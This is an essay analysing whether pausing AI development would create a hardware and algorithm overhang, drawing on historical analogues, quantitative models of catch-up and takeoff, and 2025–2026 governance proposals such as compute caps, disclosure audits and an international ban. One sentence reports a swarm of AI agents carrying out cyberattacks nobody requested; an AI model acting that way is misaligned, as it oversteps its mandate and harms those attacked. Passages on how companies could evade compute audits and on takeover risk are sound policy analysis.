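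Anton Leicht, a blogger who opposes a pause, makes a similar prediction in a reply to the post *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*. He doubts that the companies and financial arrangements behind today's AI boom would survive a pause, and he expects some compute to go to other uses. This doesn't reassure him, because developers and governments now know that advanced AI is feasible. He expects many of them to look for other routes to it, perhaps chosen to avoid detection. Those routes might rely less than today's developers do on the international chip supply chain. If he is right, slow progress after a pause could be more dangerous than a fast but visible recovery along the old route.

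Heninger's third explanation is that a ban weakens demand for the input. Makers of jet engines never depended on racing drivers, so jet engines went on improving while the speed record stood still. But AI developers are among the main buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of some specialised ones. The speed record, the survey's one partial example of catch-up, is therefore a case where the input had other customers. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* similarly predicts that catch-up will fail because the inputs lose their customers. Heninger's explanation is also consistent with the commenters' reply that a cap on training would leave plenty of customers.

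### How much the missing examples prove

The survey would be strong evidence if many of its several hundred graphs contained an imposed pause and an improving input, and nearly all of those graphs showed slow progress afterwards. Heninger found one partial example of catch-up and doesn't say how many graphs had both. He reports that many graphs have pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but technical difficulties could have caused most of those pauses. Governments rarely ban an important technology for long and then allow it again, so suitable pauses may be rare. If only three of the graphs contained one, and catch-up follows half of all such pauses, there would be a one-in-eight chance of finding no examples of catch-up.

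The method could also miss moderate catch-up, because Heninger was looking for a return to the old trend. In Gan's base case, developers recover more than half of the lost time but never quite return to the old curve. On a graph of records set every few years, this might look like an ordinary delay followed by ordinary progress. So the survey is better evidence against a sudden leap than against the partial catch-up that would reduce the losses from a pause.

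AI's main input has also grown unusually fast. In Heninger's example of a five-year ban, the compute available for training would be about a thousand times larger by the end if it kept growing fourfold a year, and 32 times larger if it only doubled each year. Neither car engines nor distillery equipment ever improved that fast. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog similarly objects that most technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

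Stein-Perlman had doubted beforehand that history would settle the question. He wrote that a great analogue would be a technology with something like training compute that increased over time until an outside force stopped it. The land speed record comes closest to that description, and it partly caught up. Heninger concludes that an overhang is plausible and worth worrying about, but that similar or slower progress after a pause is more likely, if anyone lifts the ban at all.

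### American warships after the naval treaties

One reader of the survey proposed a counterexample. At the Washington Naval Conference in the early 1920s, the leading naval powers agreed to limits that nearly ended the building of new battleship fleets. The treaty system broke down in 1936. During the Second World War the United States built ten battleships and 141 aircraft carriers, most of them small escort carriers. Counting an escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one, the reader estimated that the country had the equivalent of 7.3 full-sized carriers at the start of the war and built about eight times that number by 1945. Aircraft had also improved during the treaty years, from biplanes to faster monoplanes with stronger engines, so each new carrier was a more powerful weapon.

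Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States, possibly one for Italy, and none for the other great powers. In these figures, American tonnage rose from about 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. But a naval history blogger convinced him that the data were unreliable. They mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, got some well-known dates wrong, and seemed at some points to be off by a factor of ten. He could not find another dataset for the period that was accurate to within a factor of two.

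Better data might not have helped much. As Heninger said, the size of an industrial country's navy depends mostly on how much it chooses to spend, which depends on the international situation. Another commenter noted that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty. So we can't tell how much of the surge came from ships the country had put off building and how much from Pearl Harbor. The case does show how fast an industry can grow after a restriction when a government is willing to pay almost anything. That would matter much more for AI if a pause collapsed because of a war or an arms race than if it ended on schedule in peacetime.

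### Economies that do not rebound

Economists have studied the same question for whole economies. After a crisis, an economy might grow unusually fast until it is back on its old path, or it might return to its usual growth rate from a lower level. These match the two simple models of an AI pause, with output in place of capability.

The evidence mostly suggests that economies do not recover the output they lose in a crisis. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) compared output before and after financial and political crises in a large set of rich and poor countries. Losses from financial crises and some kinds of political crisis were large and lasting, though output partly rebounded after civil wars. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) put the lasting loss at 5 percent of output after a balance of payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign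 currency, 10 percent after a banking crisis, and 15 percent after both together. Using newer data, it also found permanent losses after ordinary recessions. Growth returned to its long-run rate but did not rise above it to make up the lost output.

A lasting loss of output amounts to a delay. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year and permanently loses 10 percent of its output will reach every later level of income about three and a half years late. After the 2008 financial crisis, advanced and emerging economies did not return to their old trend. Hakamada, Lama and Medina (2025) describe this as one of the crisis's most puzzling results, because standard models treat such shocks as temporary.

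The comparison is useful because a country in crisis also has something like an overhang. The rest of the world keeps inventing things, and the country could in principle grow faster by adopting them after the crisis. Apparently this seldom happens fast enough to make up for the damage. But a banking crisis directly harms the inputs to growth, since firms fail and investment falls. An AI pause would do the same only if it ruined the companies or drove away their investors, as Leicht expects. If developers stayed in business and kept receiving chips, the results for banking crises would be weak evidence about the effects of a pause.

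### Bombed cities and dismissed scientists

Japanese cities recovered far better after the Second World War. Davis and Weinstein studied 303 of them in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). They used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate how much the bombing had changed each city's population between 1940 and 1947, then looked at its growth afterwards. Badly hit cities grew so much faster than others that the typical city was back to its former relative size within 15 years. After adjusting for each city's growth rate before the war, Davis and Weinstein found that cities had made up about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

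Even Hiroshima, where the bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of the population, returned to its prewar growth trend. The populations of the worst-hit cities grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960, and government money for rebuilding accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Davis and Weinstein think people came back because the bombs had not destroyed what made a place attractive, such as a coast, a river or a plain.

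An optimist about catch-up could say the same of AI, since a pause would leave the chips, the published methods and the demand for AI products in place. But the study measures each city's share of Japan's population, so a city could fully regain its share while the whole country was still far behind where it would have been without the war. The study is therefore a better guide to whether one AI company could pause alone and regain its place among its rivals than to whether the whole field would catch up after a general pause. The recovery also took 15 to 20 years, much longer than the period in which catch-up could matter for AI.

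Hiroshima's recovery from the atomic bombing may not have been inevitable. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, found that the city regained its internal layout within five years, largely because people and businesses gain from being near one another. Their model also has an alternative outcome in which the city centre never recovers. AI investment could work in a similar way after a pause. Each investor's decision to return could depend on whether they expect others to, so the money may not come back if they all expect the others to stay away. Overall recovery can also hide lasting harm. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that the firebombing of Tokyo left modest inequalities that were still visible decades later, although the city had recovered in most other ways.

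*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares how much wartime bombing and the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists set back German science, and for how long. Losing 10 percent of physical capital, such as buildings, lowered scientific output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. Losing 10 percent of the scientists lowered it by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted. Dismissing the most successful scientists did the most harm, because they attracted other good ones.

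If AI research works the same way, developers could replace missing chips fairly easily after a pause, but not a scattered research team. This supports Heninger's worry about talent. The parallel is loose because AI researchers could return after a pause, while the dismissed scientists couldn't simply return when conditions improved. Science in the 1930s also needed far less equipment than AI research does now, so a growing stock of chips might make up for more of the lost talent.

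### Stem cells, the closest case to a pause

From August 2001 to March 2009, the US government barred federal funding for research on newly created lines of human embryonic stem cells. It did so on ethical grounds, and related areas of biology carried on. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated that American research in the field fell 35 to 40 percent below its expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then research rebounded, mainly at elite universities and in teams with foreign partners.

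*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found even less lasting damage. From 1999 to 2010, American scientists contributed to 34 percent of the world's publications on embryonic stem cells. Their share was 29 percent for other stem cells and 34 percent for RNA interference, a branch of genetics that arose at about the same time. American work on embryonic stem cells lagged briefly, then kept pace with both fields.

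The field had recovered years before the government lifted the restriction, so the recovery wasn't the release of an overhang. Scientists had worked around the policy, which limited federal funding but left the research legal. State governments provided $250 million in 2007 alone, and almost 30 percent of the American papers had co-authors abroad. A pause on AI with similar gaps would cause little delay and little overhang, because developers would keep working.

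Countries with tighter restrictions or strong cultural objections did fall behind. Vakili and colleagues put ten countries in this group, including Germany, Japan and France. From 1999 to 2010, they produced only 11 percent of publications on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 percent of those on other stem cells. The researchers classed these countries as constrained for the whole period, so their data can't show whether scientists there would have caught up once they were free to do the work.

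## The case that an overhang makes a pause more dangerous

If developers do catch up after a pause, they will go through the later stages of AI development faster than they would have without one. Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause for this reason. Their argument has four premises:

1. Chips, algorithms and other inputs keep accumulating while the pause holds back the most capable systems.
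2. When the pause ends, developers quickly put these inputs to use, and capabilities jump.
3. Safety researchers, governments and the public then have less time with each new level of capability before the next one arrives.
4. That time is what makes AI safe, because people learn how a system fails by studying and using it.

The argument depends on capabilities jumping after the pause, so it fails if progress resumes at its old speed. Even if capabilities do jump, the argument is incomplete, because a pause also gives researchers more time to work with existing models.

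### How much catch-up the argument needs

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that this reasoning ranks a side effect of pausing above the main effect, which is to buy time. Side effects are sometimes bigger, but the post puts the burden of proof on whoever says so. It compares gaining one point of capability in each of ten steps with gaining nothing until the last step and then all ten points at once. The steady path gives researchers more time with strong models. But if AI becomes dangerous at two points, steady progress reaches that level in the second step, while a pause delays it until the tenth. The argument also assumes that developers would make the whole leap in one step and that lessons from harmless models hold for dangerous ones.

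We can use Gan's model to compare the research time a pause adds with the time it takes away. If the pause comes at the start of the takeoff period, researchers gain its full length to work with existing models, but lose time equal to the offset with newer ones. The pause sets research back if the usefulness of a month with the newer models, relative to a month with existing ones, is greater than the length of the pause divided by the offset.

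| Twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff period | Net delay | Time lost with newer models | The pause sets research back if a month with newer models is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed proportional to compute | 2.8 months | 9.2 months | more than 1.3 months with existing ones |
| Gan's base case | 5.2 months | 6.8 months | more than 1.8 months |
| Compute grows half as fast during the pause | 8.4 months | 3.6 months | more than 3.3 months |
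| Compute does not grow during the pause | 12 months | none | no value is high enough |

If a month of safety work is worth twice as much with the newer models, the pause is a small setback in the base case, but it isn't a setback if compute grows half as fast. So the argument can succeed, but only if catch-up is strong, and strong catch-up also shortens the delay to AI's benefits.

The table covers only research time, but governments and the public also need time to adapt. Hurried steps may be riskier in themselves, a possibility that Gan tests separately.

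### Altman's argument for building AI soon

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the argument in a February 2023 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive early and for progress after that to be slow. He wrote that an early arrival would make slow progress more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", and might also make it easier for developers to coordinate. Slow progress would leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

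This is the old argument about late software, used as a reason to hurry. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more copies its makers could suddenly run. Altman said in the same essay that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute used for new models, so he wasn't arguing against every slowdown. But his reasoning counts against a pause, because any delay gives compute time to build up.

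Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an early start would prevent a jump. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page that accompanies their book, they argue that intelligence seems to have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence, for example, was gradual but still too quick for other animals to adapt. An AI that took up much of the world's computing power might find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon allow a thousand AIs to run at thousands of times human speed. There is plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. And if training needs far more hardware than running the finished AI, developers will be able to run many copies as soon as training ends.

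These points suggest that a jump could happen with or without a pause, but a pause could make it bigger by letting hardware build up.

Their more basic objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and building AIs sooner doesn't solve that. Soares had made a similar point to Altman when he commented on a draft of the 2023 essay. He didn't expect the gradual release of weaker systems to smooth out the sharp changes he feared. He also thought that if progress stopped immediately, safety researchers would have many years of work to catch up on, such as making models easier to understand. If so, they could make good use of a long pause without newer models.

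Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse Altman of using the overhang as an excuse to race. They say his later rush to build far more computing hardware showed that it was an excuse. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. In September 2025, at a data centre in Texas, he said the site was only a small part of what OpenAI was building, and that all of it together wouldn't meet the demand for ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025).

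Demand from customers is a partial defence, because chips serving users aren't idle. But a developer could switch them to training, or to running copies of a new model, so they would still add to an overhang. One participant in an online discussion of the chip plans suggested a simpler explanation, that Altman may think faster AI is good for people alive today. That would explain the chips without the overhang argument. His inconsistency is evidence about how seriously he took that argument, but it isn't much evidence about whether the argument is right. If anything, the extra chips make the overhang after a future pause larger.

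Altman has since moved towards supporting a slowdown. Workers at leading AI companies have called for one, and he and other AI leaders say they support pacing the growth of capabilities, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. By September 2026 he had talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). He accepted that a shift towards safety would have downsides, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

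On 30 November Altman went further and called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. He said he wanted to keep people in control of the future, but he still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Limits that rise in steps would release an overhang in steps, unlike a pause that ends all at once.

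### Belrose on feedback loops

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that safety depends on a feedback loop in which researchers watch how a model behaves, change it and look again. If capabilities jump, researchers have less time to do this at each level of capability. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) came from such jumps. She argued that a pause would damage the loop both during the pause, because researchers could test ideas only on existing models, and afterward, because the overhang would cause a jump in capabilities.

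Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general AI to study. She thought their mostly theoretical work had achieved very little and might have done harm by spreading mistaken ideas. But during a pause that began today, researchers would have models far stronger than GPT-3 or GPT-4 to experiment on.

Belrose expected an overhang because most pause proposals left out chip research. That research is politically harder to stop because chips have so many other uses. The amount of computation a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Cheaper computation would even strengthen existing models during the pause, since they do better when they can try many answers and check them. Lifting the pause in stages would reduce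 the jump that follows, but she expected politics to make the end rapid or haphazard.

By these figures, a short pause would produce little overhang from cheaper chips. After one year, a dollar would buy about 32 percent more compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, research would be about 15 percent faster. Gan gets a much bigger effect by assuming that developers' total compute quadruples in a year, which means buying many more chips as well as better ones. Belrose's point about chip prices is therefore much stronger against a pause of a decade or more.

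A critic in the same debate agreed that lifting all limits after a temporary stop would make a jump more likely, but said nobody was proposing this. Supporters wanted a pause to lead into lasting regulation. Belrose replied that a global agreement was very unlikely, so supporters had to defend the partial and temporary pause they might actually get.

She worried more about tyranny than about the overhang if governments managed to enforce a global pause, and she put the chance of tyranny in that case at roughly 30 to 40 percent. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a failure to align AI at only 1 to 2 percent, so even a pause that doubled this risk would add one or two percentage points. People who think misalignment is much more likely have more to fear from a jump, but they also have more to gain if researchers use the pause to reduce the risk.

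### AI that runs on consumer hardware

Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, warning of explosive progress in a world that has had no chance to learn from living with weaker AI. He also mentions a more extreme case, in which the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware. Nobody could govern it then, because inspectors can watch a few large data centres but not every home computer.

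How long this would take depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose running a dangerous model would take a thousand of today's graphics cards. If computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a single card at today's price could run the model after about 25 years. If better algorithms also halved the required computation every year, one card would be enough after about seven years. The thousand cards and the yearly halving are invented, but they show why a pause that allows research into algorithms could become unenforceable much sooner than one that stops that research.

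Unlike the danger from a sprint, this danger grows during the pause, and it matters little if the pause lasts only a year or two. One reader replied to Bostrom that a pause which ends in an overhang is a failed pause. That may be a fair definition, but we can't learn from it how often pauses would fail.

### Riché's model of a faster takeoff

Belrose and Bostrom describe the jump but don't model how it would happen. Riché (2023) offers a model in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. He tries to estimate the maximum speed of "takeoff", which he defines as the explosive progress that begins once AI can do most intellectual work, including AI research.

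The model measures capability in factors of ten and adds up three inputs: the money spent on training, the computation each dollar buys, and the capability software gets from each unit of computation. Takeoff begins when the total reaches 36, equivalent to training with 10^36 operations. Each input has a limit, and its overhang is how much it can still grow before reaching that limit.

Before takeoff, developers use up the same small percentage of each overhang every year. Once takeoff begins, the basic rate rises a hundredfold, though slow processes such as building supercomputers delay some inputs. Software has the largest overhang and the shortest delays, so it contributes most to the peak.

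The rate of software progress also depends on how many copies of the new AI its training hardware can run. Suppose a developer spends 100 times as much on a training run of the same duration, and so uses 100 times as much hardware. By the usual rule for dividing compute between model size and data, the model will be ten times larger and will learn from ten times as much data. Each copy needs only ten times as much hardware to run, so the training hardware can run ten times as many copies. Riché assumes that research speed grows with the square root of the number of copies, so ten times as many copies would make research about 3.2 times as fast.

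He then tests what happens if developers use up the investment overhang three times as fast before takeoff. Without the effect of copies, the peak speed rises about 10 percent, from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year. With that effect, it more than doubles, from 24 to 52, so AI would gain a factor of ten every week instead of about every 15 days.

Riché warns that these numbers are much more illustrative than predictive, and that the relative increase matters more than the absolute values. He chose some inputs somewhat arbitrarily, partly to make takeoff start near 2040. He also says he spent 33 hours on the work and may be wrong in important ways.

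The result depends on the assumption that takeoff always begins at the same total, so developers who have made less progress on one input must have made more on the others. Suppose they would normally reach the total with five factors of ten from software, and a pause on software research limits them to three. They then need two more from cheaper chips and bigger budgets. When takeoff begins, two extra factors of ten of software improvement remain for AI researchers to find, and the bigger budgets mean there are more of those researchers.

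Spending faster has the same effect, because developers reach the starting point with more money and less software progress. They again have a larger software overhang and more copies to work through it. The model is therefore an argument against both pausing software research and rushing to spend more on training. Riché concludes that improving software before takeoff could make AI safer, and that open-source developers may help because they can't afford to compete on scale. He also suggests it might be safer to run ten very expensive AI researchers in 2029 than to wait and run 10,000 cheaper ones in 2030.

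A pause that only caps the size of training runs has a different effect in this model because it holds down investment but still lets people improve software. If takeoff began under the cap, the peak would be lower. If governments lifted the cap just before takeoff, developers could quickly use existing chips. The model doesn't cover this second case well because it assumes that increasing investment takes about ten months.

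We can't tell from a higher peak how much time researchers would lose, or how much a pause would have given them beforehand. Riché's model leaves out changes in the date of takeoff. One commenter pointed out that the investment overhang also changes, growing as the world spends more on AI chips. Spending quickly gives the overhang less time to grow, so the model underrates the benefits of spending quickly. Another commenter noted that takeoff reaches its maximum speed only if nobody is controlling it, and that a pause might help people gain that control.

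### Whether spending more now slows progress later

Riché finds that spending more can make takeoff faster, while Altman expected that building AI sooner would make it slower. Which is right depends largely on how much further spending can rise. In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) describes a period he calls the ramp-up, when training runs grow because developers spend more and because computation gets cheaper. Once the leading developer reaches the most it is willing to spend, training runs grow more slowly, mainly through cheaper computation.

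Scaling up now can slow progress later only if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives after spending has reached this ceiling, when developers have no spare budget for a sudden leap. If it arrives while spending is still rising, faster spending mainly brings it sooner, and developers can still spend much more. Riché agrees that early spending doesn't change the speed of takeoff if spending would have reached its ceiling before takeoff anyway.

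Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run costs $1 billion and spending grows tenfold a year up to a ceiling of $100 billion. The computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, and algorithms stay the same. A pause holds spending at $1 billion for the first three years.

| Compute that transformative AI needs | Arrival without a pause | Arrival with a three-year pause | Net delay |
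|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times today's largest run | year 1.5 | year 4.2 | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 times today's largest run | year 8.3 | year 8.3 | none |

If AI needs 50 times today's compute, the pause delays it by 2.7 years and shortens the time researchers have with improving models by only about four months. If it needs 1,000 times today's compute, spending reaches its ceiling well before the AI arrives, with or without the pause, and developers have to wait for cheaper chips. The danger argument is far stronger in this second case, because the pause doesn't delay the AI and researchers have three years less with improving models.

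The same holds for a slowdown in spending. If spending took six years to reach its ceiling instead of two, the AI that needs 50 times today's compute would arrive in year 3.7 instead of year 1.5, but the one that needs 1,000 times today's compute would still arrive in year 8.3.

Gloor concludes that opponents of compute limits have two options. They can be confident that transformative AI won't arrive during the ramp-up, which he thought unwarranted in 2023. Or they can accept that an early arrival would probably end in disaster, and argue that limits would do even more harm if AI arrives later. He doubted this too, because slowing down too late is irreversible, while slowing down too early might still be fine.

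He granted that early scaling can sometimes help. If someone had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3 many years earlier, safety researchers would have had something useful to study, and the world might have been better off. But by 2023 researchers already had large language models to work with, and nobody could rule out that the ramp-up would lead to transformative AI.

Spending did have a lot of room to grow. In 2025 OpenAI alone secured deals for computing power worth up to $1.5 trillion. Early scaling would slow later progress only if AGI arrived after this growth in spending had ended. Altman's case for AGI arriving early is therefore strongest if AGI is still fairly far away.

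## The case for designing a pause around the overhang

The designers of a pause can decide which resources accumulate during it and how companies may use them. Some proposals try to stop chips or methods from accumulating. Others let compute grow but direct it to serving customers or to safety research. If such rules work, developers can't advance in a rapid burst when the pause ends, but they also make up less of the lost time, so AI arrives later.

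### Stopping the build-up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted an agreement for the kind of ban that he and Soares want. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead it and bring in as many other countries as they can. These are its main limits:

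| Activity | Status under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10^24 operations | illegal |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | legal with approval and monitoring |
| Training runs below 10^22 operations | legal without approval |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | legal only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards more capable general AI | illegal, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars |

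Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would need about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24. Under the upper limit of 10^24, companies couldn't legally repeat some of the training runs they have already done. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Companies could keep using the models they have already trained.

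The agreement restricts research because better algorithms would undermine a cap on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, sixteen chips could do the work of 432 after three years. After ten years, a legal run of 10^24 operations would match one of about 6 × 10^28 with today's methods. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computation. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

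The draft is much more lenient about chips. Inspectors would locate existing chips, track new ones and check how owners use them, but the chips could go on running existing models. The agreement would therefore prevent most of an algorithmic overhang but let a hardware overhang grow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country which broke the agreement might then be able to build superintelligence quickly. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to preserve the benefits of current AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to make up for the added risk.

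A complete freeze on chips and algorithms would also eliminate the offset, so a one-year pause would delay AI by the full year. The added delay is proportionally smaller for a long halt, and Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades. If a twenty-year halt came at the start of Gan's 18-month takeoff period, preventing catch-up would lengthen the net delay from about eighteen and a half years to twenty. By Bostrom's count, the extra 18 months would mean about 93 million more deaths, but anyone who supports such a long halt has already accepted about twelve times as many.

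### Plan A and its banned algorithms

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, is stricter about compute growth and more lenient about algorithms. It aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China would agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, verify each other's compliance, and spend a cautious decade working on alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Governments would also auction permits to limit how fast new compute and robots come into use, and pay the proceeds to citizens, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

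Companies could keep looking for better algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that anyone who broke the deal could start using all the banned methods almost at once. If the consortium had held back five years of progress at the historical rate, a defector's training run would be as effective as one 243 times larger without those methods. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also gain enough compute and software for a dangerous intelligence explosion.

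The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute unused for capabilities work, and that this compute could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the surplus compute would be destroyed if the agreement collapsed. People could use the chips for other purposes until then, but a collapse would leave much less hardware for rapid capabilities work.

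Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that how much the overhang matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a software-driven explosion, the accumulated compute could cause an explosion that wouldn't otherwise have happened. So the people least worried about AI have the most to lose if Plan A breaks down.

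### Moving compute to other work

A government acting alone can limit how its own companies use their chips, though it can't control chips worldwide. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow down for about a year before China caught up, and its August post lists four ways to slow down.

The simplest design is a temporary pause in which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Some inputs would still accumulate, because companies might generate training data early and store it, and engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. A milder rule would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The government could instead let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, or cap the risk each company may impose. According to the post, the danger from unused compute is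 less important for a domestic slowdown than for an international agreement, which could last much longer.

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a more specific plan. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. From January 2027, companies could use at most 15 percent of their compute for capabilities research, which includes any work that makes AI stronger, even if it also helps with safety. In an example with a slightly looser limit, capabilities research falls from 64 percent of compute to 19 percent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent.

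Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15 percent cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year's delay probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to put Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place.

Gan's equation gives a similar delay if the cap is permanent. A cut from 64 to 15 percent would slow research to √(15/64), or about 48 percent, of its normal speed. If the cap began at the start of the takeoff period, the delay would be about nine months by the end of that period and would approach 12.6 months if development continued under the same rule. If companies instead returned to 64 percent after a year, they would finish the takeoff period in month 20.9, only 2.9 months late, so most of the delay depends on what replaces the cap.

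A cap on research compute works only if research speed depends heavily on compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it does. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's AI research to help from AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the company's growing research compute. In the model he uses, research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.45, close to Gan's square root. With human and AI labour unchanged, the cut from 64 to 15 percent would slow research to about 52 percent of its normal speed.

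Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to slow progress without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Neither reason concerns spare chips. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

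In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but calls for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. This approach would leave less to catch up on than a full stop, because companies would keep training models and learning from them. An overhang could still grow if their compute increased faster than the rules let them use it, but a speed limit that stayed in force could prevent rapid catch-up no matter how many chips they had accumulated.

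### How quickly the compute could move back

A company could quickly return compute to capabilities research because it already has the chips and data centres. Raising that research's share of compute from 15 to 64 percent would roughly double its speed. The main obstacle is lost revenue, because in Larsen and Dean's example the reversal would take away almost two-thirds of the compute that customers were using. The company might accept that loss if it thought superintelligence was close.

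Regular disclosures would make it harder to do this secretly. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing one every two weeks. They warn that the basic auditing method isn't robust enough if companies have a strong reason to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company under a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent, which would make its research about 18 percent faster by Gan's equation. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs such disclosures, because companies could otherwise do forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors.

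The AI Futures Project counts a quick return as an advantage because the United States could speed up again if China were about to pull ahead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If both countries spent the same share on research, American research would be three times as fast under Gan's square-root relationship. But the same compute could also be used for a dangerous sprint, so supporters of reallocation must account for that risk as well as the advantage over China.

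Technical limits on the chips could slow the return. In Plan A, engineers modify chips so that they can run models but not train them. This would make it harder to start a large training run, but the chips might still run copies of an AI that does research. The more AI research AIs do, the less a ban on training would limit progress.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining a compute cap with a rule that companies may use only older models for research, because the cap slows progress immediately and the rule has longer-term benefits. But the rule would create a different kind of overhang, since the newer models would already exist and be ready to use. In Gan's scenario, if the newest model were ahead of the newest one that researchers could use by half the takeoff period's capability range, lifting the rule would make research about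 three times as fast overnight.

### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan proposes using the overhang for safety through a strategy called "learn-then-replay". A developer first pauses capabilities research and uses all its compute for safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken without the pause, at the same speed but later. Because its compute has grown in the meantime, it needs a smaller share for capabilities research and can use the rest for safety.

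Suppose the developer's compute doubles every six months, and it would normally spend half of it on capabilities research. If it would have had total compute K at some stage of development without the pause, it would have spent K/2. After a one-year delay, it has 4K at the same stage, so it can spend the same K/2 by using one eighth of its compute. As long as the doubling continues, one eighth is enough throughout the takeoff period. Each capability then arrives exactly twelve months late, because the developer does not rush to catch up, and seven eighths of its compute is available for other work.

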